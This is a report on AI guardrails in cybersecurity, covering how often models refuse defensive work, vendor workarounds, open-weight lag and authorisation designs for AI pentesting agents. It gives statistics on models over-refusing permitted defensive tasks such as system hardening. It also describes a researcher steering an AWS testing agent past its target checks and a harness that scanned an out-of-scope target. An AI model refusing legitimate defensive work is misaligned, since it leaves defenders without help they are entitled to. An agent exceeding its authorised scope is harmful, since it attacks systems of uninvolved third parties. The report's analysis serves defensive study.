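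The refusals are easy to understand because a log of an attack is full of attack commands. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) criticizes the guardrails because they "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one".

Bianco writes that switching models delayed the response. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no delay, and reports that AI let the team do in hours what would usually take days. The refusals therefore probably did Hugging Face little harm. But its business is hosting open-weight models, and as Bianco points out, most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly.

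Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. Running the model themselves also keeps stolen credentials and attack data in-house, which matters even if a hosted model would answer their requests.

Vetted access might also have helped, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand, because the intruder spread through several groups of servers over one weekend.

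### How often models refuse defensive work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from students in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, along with the answers of three models. The competition is an unusually good source of honest requests because the American student teams are defending live systems against professional attackers. The study counted 12.2% of the answers as refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3.

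The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (locking down its settings), 34.3% about malware analysis, and 18.9% about incident response. They refused no requests for log analysis. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's products. Some of the refusals are also easier to defend than others. One student, for example, asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, as training for a team.

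The refusal counts are also rough. A program looked for phrases typical of refusals, including warnings that something "could be misused", so it probably flagged some helpful answers that included a caution. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, half of which the program had flagged as refusals, and agreed on only 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds.

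That may be too cautious about the overall figure. The hand check implies that about 35 of the 100 flagged answers weren't refusals, and that the program missed about five real refusals among the 100 unflagged ones. Most of the 2,390 answers were unflagged, so if the same error rates hold for all of them, the two kinds of mistake cancel out and the true rate is still about 12%. But the highest rates would fall. The figure for hardening would drop from 43.8% to about 31%, which is still very high for a task that consists of closing off ways to attack a system.

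*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten much newer models in a more controlled way. For each of 430 published vulnerabilities, the researchers separately asked the models to find and explain the flaw in the source code, to produce a proof of concept, and to produce a working exploit. They treated every request for an explanation as safe and every request for an exploit as risky.

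Proofs of concept vary in how much they help an attacker. One that only crashes a text editor helps very little, while one that runs commands on a server is practically an attack already. Three security experts scored each proof from one to four, with higher scores for those that would take less work to misuse. The 157 proofs that scored one or two were counted as low-risk, and the other 273 as high-risk.

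| Model | Low-risk proofs refused | High-risk proofs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Almost none | Almost none |

None of the ten models was good at telling low-risk proofs from high-risk ones. Five refused all the proofs and four refused hardly any. Opus 4.8 refused the low-risk proofs more often than the high-risk ones. It also takes over when Fable 5 blocks a request, so a defender blocked while doing this kind of work will usually get a second refusal.

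Refusing requests for the low-risk proofs probably protected very little. The researchers gave two open-weight models a finished proof and asked them to turn it into an exploit. Proofs with a score of four raised DeepSeek's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27, and proofs with a score of three also helped. The benefit jumped between scores of two and three, so the guardrails blocked 157 requests whose answers would have been little use to an attacker.

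The five strictest models also refused every request for an exploit, and they refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. GPT-6 Astra was at the low end because it refused only five of the 430 requests to explain a flaw. Opus 5.5 was at the high end and refused nearly half of those requests. Anthropic already let users of Opus 5 search source code for flaws, so if the same policy applies to Opus 5.5, many of its refusals were mistakes by Anthropic's own standards.

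The researchers' main measure adds the share of safe requests a model answers to the share of risky ones it refuses, and subtracts one. A model that followed a simple rule, explaining every flaw and refusing everything else, would score 0.733, higher than any guardrail in the test. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with 0.724, by doing almost exactly that.

Like the guardrails, the experts found the line hard to draw. Any two of them agreed on how to classify a given proof about 82% of the time. The test ran only once per model, and it covered Opus 5.5 rather than Fable 5.2, whose blocks Anthropic has cut considerably since June.

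Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5% came from the provider's filters or a fallback rather than the model itself. Removing the filters wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because they act first and the test can't show what the model would have done without them. OpenAI also found in August that lifting the classifiers barely changed how many advanced requests GPT-5.6 Sol completed.

Some filters also act late. Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens (fragments of text) before a refusal. A defender pays for that work and then has to start again elsewhere. A late refusal doesn't always stop an attacker, either. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working proof or exploit in its workspace before the refusal.

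### When honest context makes things worse

In the student competition, claiming permission seemed to make refusals more likely for defenders, although such claims had helped attackers. Prompts with phrases such as "blue team", the usual name for defenders, or "authorized" were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other prompts.

The refusal rate fell to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues had a model remove the students' claims about their role from these prompts, so the claims themselves probably caused some of the refusals. They suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with bypass attempts. Students may also have mentioned their role mostly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the difference in refusal rates.

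Their most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts that contained both a claim of permission and an attack-related word. Their other published averages imply that there were only about ten such prompts, so the figure deserves little weight.

Saebo and colleagues tried something similar on five newer models and 50 of their vulnerabilities. They added a short introduction that described the user as a student, a company's security engineer, a penetration tester or somebody running a benchmark. The introductions barely changed the behavior of three models. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of the risky requests without an introduction and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of safe requests it answered fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%.

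So the same few sentences made one model more useful to attackers and another less useful to defenders. Whether a company trains its model to accept such claims or to treat them as suspicious, it will misjudge some users.

### What a refusal can reveal

*When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a side effect of refusals that it calls Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery. It argues that a guardrail's reaction can be a sign of a problem in the code, which defenders can interpret and act on.

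If a model reviews a large program without trouble and the guardrails then block its answer about one part, the block may mean the model found a serious flaw there. The user learns where to look even without seeing the answer.

How much a block reveals about a file depends on how often the guardrails make mistakes. Suppose a program has 1,000 files, ten of which contain a serious flaw. If the guardrails block nine of those ten and also 50 harmless files, about 15% of the blocked files have a serious flaw, compared with 1% of all files. A block is then a useful hint, but most blocked files are harmless. If a better classifier blocks the same nine files and only five harmless ones, the share rises to 64%.

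A company that reduces its false positives to please defenders therefore makes each remaining block more informative. This is awkward for a rule like the one Anthropic launched Fable 5 with, which blocked flaws that other models would miss. If that rule were perfectly accurate, a user could infer from any block that the code contained a hard-to-find flaw.

Defenders can make better use of the hint when the software is private, because they're the ones who have the code. With open-source software, an attacker can get the same hint.

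### Security firms spread their bets

Security companies have started to design their products to work around refusals. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that they increasingly send work to several models and run open-weight ones themselves. If one model declines a task, the product passes it to another. The Agentic SOC Alliance, which fifteen vendors formed in July, has proposed a common design that keeps a security team's data and rules separate from the AI model, so that the team can swap the model without rebuilding everything else.

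Engineers at ExtraHop, which sells software for detecting intruders, asked AI agents to investigate whether someone had exploited a known Windows flaw, and many of the models refused. The models refused at different points, which makes switching between them worthwhile.

Even if no model ever refused, a company that wants good coverage would still need more than one. Palo Alto Networks found in its own tests that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and that the leading models found surprisingly different ones.

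The June recall gave security teams another reason to use open-weight models. O'Connor and Roccia advise teams to treat any AI model as a "revocable dependency", which they can lose overnight because of an outage, a retirement or a government letter. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it whatever the provider or the Commerce Department decides.

Villamil (2026), in *Frontier AI gap drives CrowdStrike SafeMind security models*, reports that CrowdStrike developed its own security model, SafeMind, with Nvidia, with agents for both attack and defence. CrowdStrike already had vetted access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so vetting has probably not removed its need for a model of its own.

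Most defenders can't copy CrowdStrike. Bianco concedes that most security teams can't realistically build and run a leading model. He recommends that they at least measure how often their models refuse and keep a second model ready. Running a downloaded model is much cheaper than training one, but it still requires suitable hardware and someone who can set it up, and a school or small hospital may have neither.

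### Attackers can switch too

An open-weight model answers whoever runs it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given by the non-profit SaferAI. Hugging Face used the same model to rescue its investigation. The model's successor, GLM-5.3, answered all 1,290 requests from Saebo and colleagues, including the 430 for exploits.

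On the tasks whose results the researchers could check, the three open-weight models succeeded at 62% to 68% of the safe requests and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. Opus 4.8 succeeded at 21.6% of the risky requests and GPT-5.6 Terra at 41.4%. The five strictest models succeeded at none of the risky requests because they refused them all.

The open-weight models' lead was smaller on safe requests than on risky ones. Opus 5.5 refused every proof, but when only proofs with the lowest risk score counted as safe, it still succeeded at 66.2% of safe requests, compared with 63.1% for DeepSeek, because it was better at explanations. A defender who mostly needs explanations may be better off with a stronger model, even if it is stricter.

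Bianco writes that attackers avoid the safety penalty entirely, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. He adds that state-backed groups did this after AI companies banned them. His claim that attackers avoid the penalty entirely seems slightly overstated, because an attacker who moves to an open-weight model gives up whatever lead the closed models have. The attackers in Anthropic's September report were still using Claude, so they presumably thought it was worth some trouble.

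Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports, but it also recognises the benefits of a model that keeps data private and that no provider can switch off.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

The value of guarding a closed model depends on how soon an unguarded open-weight model matches it. Researchers usually measure this lag as the time between the best closed models reaching a level of performance and a new open-weight model reaching the same level.

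| Who measured it | When | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | An index of many skills | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka | December 2026 | General benchmark scores | About 3 months |

The July figure comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On one of its two tests, a set of 70 tasks from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, compared the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best closed models available to the public.

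Raschka's estimate of three months and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven can both be right. Raschka used scores that combine many kinds of task, so a model can do well by catching up in general coding and reasoning while staying further behind in hacking. Epoch AI also found a shorter lag on its broad index (four months) than on cyber (six to seven). Those two results are easier to compare because the same group produced both, but they cover different parts of the year.

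The closed models have also improved unusually fast at hacking, and Mythos Preview is well ahead of the earlier trend. Open-weight models fall further behind when this happens, even if they keep improving at their usual pace.

It is harder to say whether the cyber gap is growing or shrinking. AISI's measurements suggest it shrank between 2025 and July 2026. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's July range, but the two come from different tests, so the difference may not reflect a real change.

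These figures compare models, but a skilled user can get more out of a weaker one. O'Connor and Roccia argue that the software around a model, which gives it tools and lets it check its own work, matters more than the model. Their best example is a research team that built such software around a mid-range open-weight model and found ten zero-days in Chrome, two of which Google confirmed as critical. A well-organised attacker may therefore be less than six months behind, while someone who just downloads a model and types in a question is probably further back.

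### What a few months are worth

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview roughly six to seven months before Epoch AI's October finding. If open-weight models trail it by the usual lag, anyone could download a model about as good at hacking by the autumn of 2026. It may take somewhat longer, because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of the trend. Either way, restricting access to one model delays attackers by months, and OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 had shortened that delay even before the open-weight models arrived.

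Gates that delay attackers by only a few months can still be very useful, because defenders can use that time to fix software. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that he sees Fable 5's guardrails as "speed bumps rather than barricades". He doubts they will stop the most determined attackers, but he considers the delay valuable.

The speed of recent repairs supports him. The React team released a patch for React2Shell four days after Davidson reported it. The PHP flaws took 71 days from the first report to the public patch, which is slow but still less than half of six months. A defender with a much better model than the attackers have can find such a flaw and get it fixed before the attackers know where to look. Each stronger model makes it possible to find new flaws, so defenders gain another few months if they receive it first.

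The number of flaws limits how much defenders gain from a head start over attackers. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a large program, and the program's developers can repair 100 a month. With a six-month lead, 400 flaws are left when attackers get a model that can find them, and with a three-month lead, 700 are left. More programmers to write and check patches might therefore help as much as a longer lead.

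A lead in finding flaws also doesn't help much once the fix is public. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so a fix can appear in the public code before the updated version ships. The model produced exploits for six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Guardrails on Fable or Astra don't affect this, because attackers can already download GLM 5.3. Mozilla could do more by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

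The months of head start also help only defenders who can use the better model. A small company that has no vetted access and turns to GLM 5.3 after a refusal gets no head start, because it is searching its systems with the same tool as the attackers. It still has the advantages of having its own source code and being able to test whatever it likes without hiding.

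## Differential access and other proposed designs

Ten months before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the policy proposal *Asymmetry by Design* (June 2025) set out how a company might release such a model. Its approach, called differential access, is to shape who can use a model's hacking capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

The proposal argues that AI companies usually consider how people could misuse a skill, but seldom consider which defenders could safely use it. Refusing everyone is also risky because attackers may get the same skill by using an open-weight model, stealing a closed one or building their own. Defenders then face attacks they had no chance to prepare for.

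### Matching the model to the defender

| Approach | Kind of capability | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Low risk, such as skills that open-weight models already have | Everyone, with discounts and technical help for defenders |
| Manage access | Medium risk | Vetted users, in tiers, with monitoring |
| Deny by default | Highest risk, such as giving a criminal gang the powers of a state | A few defenders, or only the developer and governments |

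To choose an approach, a developer first rates the model on a UK AI Security Institute scale that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The developer rates each kind of cyber work separately and uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 on one skill and 5 on another counts as a 5. Guardrails can lower the effective level, as they do on Fable 5, until someone bypasses them.

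The developer then rates defenders on two qualities. Maturity means how secure an organisation is and how well it could use the tools. Criticality means how much damage would follow if somebody broke into it. The proposal gives priority to three kinds of defender:

- Keystone Defenders are high on both. Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike are examples.
- Low-Maturity Critical Actors matter a great deal but can't easily adopt AI. Many power companies run control systems that are decades old, so the proposal would often give the tools to the security firms that protect them.
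- Force Multipliers are skilled but less critical, such as bug bounty hunters and academics. They come second in line.

Small businesses, which tend to be low on both, get no priority. The proposal also predicts that Force Multipliers would be among the first to lose access if a model's skill increased sharply, because they are numerous and hard to oversee. OpenAI did roughly this when it kept standard guardrails on Astra for most individuals in Daybreak Blue.

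### Four schemes and what became of them

The proposal ends with four example schemes.

| Scheme | What it offers | Nearest real version |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerator for infrastructure security | Early, cheap access for firms that protect power grids and similar systems | Mythos models inside security firms' products |
| B. Authorisation for security researchers | Dual-use help for large numbers of vetted researchers | Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
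| C. Rapid response force | New models for a small group of Keystone Defenders | Project Glasswing |
| D. Adversarial testing as a service | The model's owner tests other people's systems and keeps the model | Anthropic's free scans of open-source code |

Scheme B most directly addresses the problem of telling defenders from attackers. The developer trains a filter to recognise dual-use requests, such as those for a proof-of-concept exploit, and blocks them for ordinary users. Researchers who want this help pass an identity check at sign-up and authenticate again whenever they use the advanced features. They also accept more detailed logging, which helps the developer spot misuse or a stolen login. Governments could offer legal protection (a safe harbour) to developers who keep to agreed safeguards and to researchers who use the tools for security research.

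The scheme might cover tens of thousands of skilled people. Companies have since built most of the system it proposed, but they let fewer people use it. The proposal gives the example of an independent researcher who gets help with exploits, but Anthropic now reserves exploit development for organisations, and OpenAI does the same for its most permissive models.

Existing tiers mostly lack two other parts of the proposal. The first is independent accreditation. The proposal suggests that an outside body could accredit security experts, partly because an AI company may otherwise have to vet its own competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI still make these decisions themselves, though Anthropic involves the US government for its top tier. The second is a narrow model for defenders, with its other dangerous skills removed. The proposal warns that bypasses can defeat refusals and filters, so removing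 a skill might be safer, if anyone can do that without ruining the model. The public tiers of 2026 still depend on refusals and filters.

### Findings instead of the model

All four schemes mostly determine who gets access. Other designs limit what users can do with that access, or supply one of the facts that can't be verified from a prompt.

| Design | Status in December 2026 | Missing fact it supplies |
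|---|---|---|
| Findings and patches only | In use | Consent, if the project opts in |
| Proof of ownership | In use at some testing services | Whose system it is |
| Authorisation checked outside the model | Prototypes | Who, whose system and with what consent |
| Head start | In use | Who |

Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, now runs on Mythos 5.2. Customers can connect up to eight repositories to one project. Connecting a repository shows that they can read the code, not that they own it, but ownership matters less here because the scanner doesn't give them exploits.

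Anthropic is extending the idea to other companies' products. A security firm can build Mythos into a tool that, for example, only returns patches, and the firm's customers never prompt the model themselves. In October Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing applications for such products. It now accepts applications for defensive work and aims to decide on each in about a week, but it still doesn't accept them for products that let customers prompt the model.

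Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes OSS Scanner as a service that periodically scans open-source projects for free, using Anthropic's strongest models. Projects have to opt in, so Anthropic has their consent before it scans them.

This design can fail by producing more findings than anyone can check. In six months Anthropic found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software, and people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. The severity ratings are also unreliable. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that only one of eight "Critical" ratings held up. The maintainers of Temporal Server, for example, scored one of those flaws 2.3, or Low, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Code alone seldom reveals this kind of condition,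 and a customer who can't question the model has no way to tell it about one.

A scanner that lists flaws in code is also no use for much other defensive work. In July, for example, Hugging Face needed help reading an intruder's log.

### Proof that the customer controls the target

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an AI agent that runs penetration tests. According to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*, the agent tests only domains, or web addresses, that the customer has verified. To verify a domain, the customer places a unique token from AWS in the domain's public records or on the web server, which someone without control of the site shouldn't be able to do. Aikido's *Domain Verification* describes the same requirement at another AI testing service. Companies that issue security certificates for websites have long used similar checks, as a draft from the IETF,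 the internet standards body, explains.

Suppose each of the 1,000 people in the running example wants an AI agent to try the React2Shell exploit on a live website, and 700 of the 990 defenders run the sites they want to test. Those 700 can place the token and start. The other 290 work for clients and have to ask them to place it. The ten attackers can't place it on their victims' sites, so the check separates them from defenders who sent identical text.

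Site verification only works if the agent runs the exploit itself and doesn't give the user the code. Otherwise, an attacker can verify a site of their own and use the exploit somewhere else.

The check can also go wrong. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports that the researcher Richard Fan confused the AWS verification process and got the agent to test websites Fan did not control. IANS, a security advisory firm, recommends confirming ownership again before every target and action. Verifying a domain also covers all its subdomains, some of which another company may run. AWS manually grants exceptions to testers who have permission but can't complete the check. These testers have to explain in writing why they are authorised, and AWS again has to judge whether the explanation is true.

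Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program don't require this kind of proof for each target.

### Authorisation that the model can't change

George Gerchow, an IANS expert, advises putting controls outside the model, "where it cannot talk its way past them". This also protects against a user who manipulates the model.

dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, describes how this could work in a penetration test. The client signs a digital grant that names the tester, the systems they may test, the most drastic action allowed and the dates. The software around the model checks every action against the grant before carrying it out. If the grant covers a shop's website from Monday to Friday, the agent can't attack the shop's bank, whatever the prompt claims. Nothing in the conversation can widen the grant, though it can narrow it.

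dos Santos tried this in NeuroSploit, an open-source testing program that dos Santos also develops. It behaved correctly in five of six cases, including forged and expired grants. In the sixth, the main target lay outside the grant, and the program began scanning it anyway and logged the start as allowed. This is a bad case to get wrong, since it is exactly what an attacker would try.

Another weakness of the tested version is that it uses the same secret key to sign grants and to check them, so a tester who holds the key could sign their own grants. Dos Santos recommends a pair of keys instead, with the client keeping the signing key.

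*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests a more general version for AI agents. Researchers listed the permitted actions and resources for each task, and a separate service checked each request against the list. The strictest passes were tied to a private key, so a stolen pass was useless without the key. The version using these passes succeeded in all eight planned tests. But someone still has to write the list, because the service doesn't infer from the instructions what the user should be allowed to do.

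A client may not want to show its contract to an AI company. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a small prototype that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a tester could use such a proof to show that a request is within the agreed scope while keeping the contract private.

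A signed grant can supply all three missing facts, but only if the client is genuine. An attacker could invent a client, list a hospital's servers and sign the grant. A remedy is to combine the two designs and accept a signature only from someone who has proved control of the listed systems. The check also has to run on a computer the attacker doesn't control, or the attacker can remove it. Like proof of ownership, the check restricts only actions, so it doesn't stop the model from writing out an exploit as text.

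### A head start before general release

Project Glasswing is the best-known example of giving defenders a head start, and OpenAI did something similar with Astra's strongest cyber abilities. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that companies agree on a standard period, such as 90 days in which the makers of major software can use a new model to search their own products for flaws. The industry has not adopted such a standard.

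The figure follows a custom for reporting flaws. Anthropic explains that people usually publish a new vulnerability 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Fable 5 came out 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So a flaw that a partner found on the first day could still have been unpatched and secret nearly four weeks after the public got a model able to find it, with only Fable 5's guardrails to stop attackers from using the model to do so.

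A head start for defenders establishes who the users are, but not what they target. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls it sensible to start with the largest vendors, because models work best on software like their training data, such as the major browsers and Linux. A hospital running old, unusual software therefore gains less from the head start. The head start also fails if outsiders gain access early, as they reportedly did with Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement.

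### Two maintainers without a security department

Thousands of companies might use an open-source library that two people outside the United States maintain in their spare time, with no security staff. If the maintainers suspect a serious flaw in the library, they will want to know whether it is real.

*Asymmetry by Design* classifies the library's maintainers as Low-Maturity Critical Actors, because their library is critical and their security is immature. But they have no processes for monitoring AI use and no record of handling security incidents, and both are among the proposal's minimum standards.

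| Route | Would it admit them? | On what proof |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Probably, one at a time and on a paid plan | Photo ID, perhaps a live selfie, and a description of their security work |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | No, organisations only | – |
| Claude Security | Only with an Enterprise plan | – |
| OSS Scanner | Probably | The project opts in |
| Daybreak Blue | Perhaps, if OpenAI offers it where they live | Identity check, security key and OpenAI's assessment of their work |
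| Subsidised Daybreak access | Unclear | A form about what they protect |
| OpenAI's Codex for Open Source | Perhaps | Evidence that the library matters |
| Head start | Only if a company picks them | The importance of their code |

Defense Access best fits their immediate problem because it covers checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Their country might count against them. Anthropic lists the local legal environment and the risk of being forced to hand over access among its reasons for turning down organisations, and it may consider both for individuals too.

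The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* reports that the funding will also initially prioritise US organisations with limited security resources. Maintainers can register, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* does not promise them funding or access.

Other programs also favor popular projects. Willison (2026), in *Codex for Open Source*, notes that Anthropic offered six months of its Max plan free to maintainers whose projects had at least 5,000 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, or a million downloads from npm, a code library service. OpenAI asks about similar numbers but also lets applicants explain why their project matters. This is fairer to maintainers of libraries that other programs install automatically, since users may never have heard of those libraries, though OpenAI still decides at its sole discretion.

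Anthropic's listed requirements for individuals establish who the two people are, but don't include proof that they control the library. A domain check would cover only the project's website. A company could instead ask them to add a token to the code repository, which costs nothing and is hard to fake. But control of the repository wouldn't prove good intentions. The person who planted the back door found in the XZ Utils compression software in 2024 had spent years becoming one of its maintainers.

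Once the two maintainers have access, they may need people more than a model. Suppose a scan returns 40 findings and each takes three hours to check. Those 120 hours of work would take six weeks if each maintainer can spare ten hours a week. OpenAI's Patch the Planet handles this better. TestingCatalog reports that engineers from Trail of Bits check the findings, remove duplicates and write patches before the maintainers see them. But only a little over 30 projects had signed up at launch, including curl and Python. Anthropic's $35 million in credits for open-source security goes to organisations that help maintainers, so the two would benefit only if one of those organisations chose their library.

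### Objections and replies

Every check burdens small defenders most. A bank can pay for an Enterprise plan and certified testers, but the two maintainers can't. Companies respond by offering subsidies and arguing that fixing widely used software protects everyone who runs it. This is a good response for software flaws but a weaker one for badly configured systems. *Asymmetry by Design* examines five attacks on infrastructure, including the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, and finds that bad configuration was the main problem in all of them. But turning on two-factor login doesn't require a model that can write exploits, so small defenders probably lose less from being shut out of the restricted tiers than from public guardrails that block ordinary questions about hardening a system.

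Monitoring raises a different worry, because it leaves the provider with records of its customers' unpatched flaws. Anthropic plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated checks on records that stay in the customer's own cloud. It wasn't generally available in early December, and two volunteers are unlikely to have such a cloud anyway. *Asymmetry by Design* points to encryption that allows data to be analyzed without being read, but warns that companies may compete for customers by monitoring them less. That could improve privacy but catch fewer attackers.

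The complaint about private gatekeeping goes beyond Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Competition between the two companies helps a little, since a defender rejected by one can apply to the other, but both reject individuals who want the most permissive models. Published criteria and an independent accreditor would help more. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, a security executive advises colleagues not to count on exclusive access and to assume that their attackers have capable models too.

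Approved users can also leak what they get. *The waitlist is not the control* (Kale, 2026) argues that a vendor's approval doesn't mean an organisation is ready to use such a model safely. Better vetting can't fully solve this, but limiting each grant reduces the damage. A stolen Claude Security report reveals flaws in one company's code. A stolen signed grant for a five-day test would let the thief attack only the listed systems, and only during those five days. A stolen login to a model that writes exploits would let the thief attack anyone until the theft was noticed.
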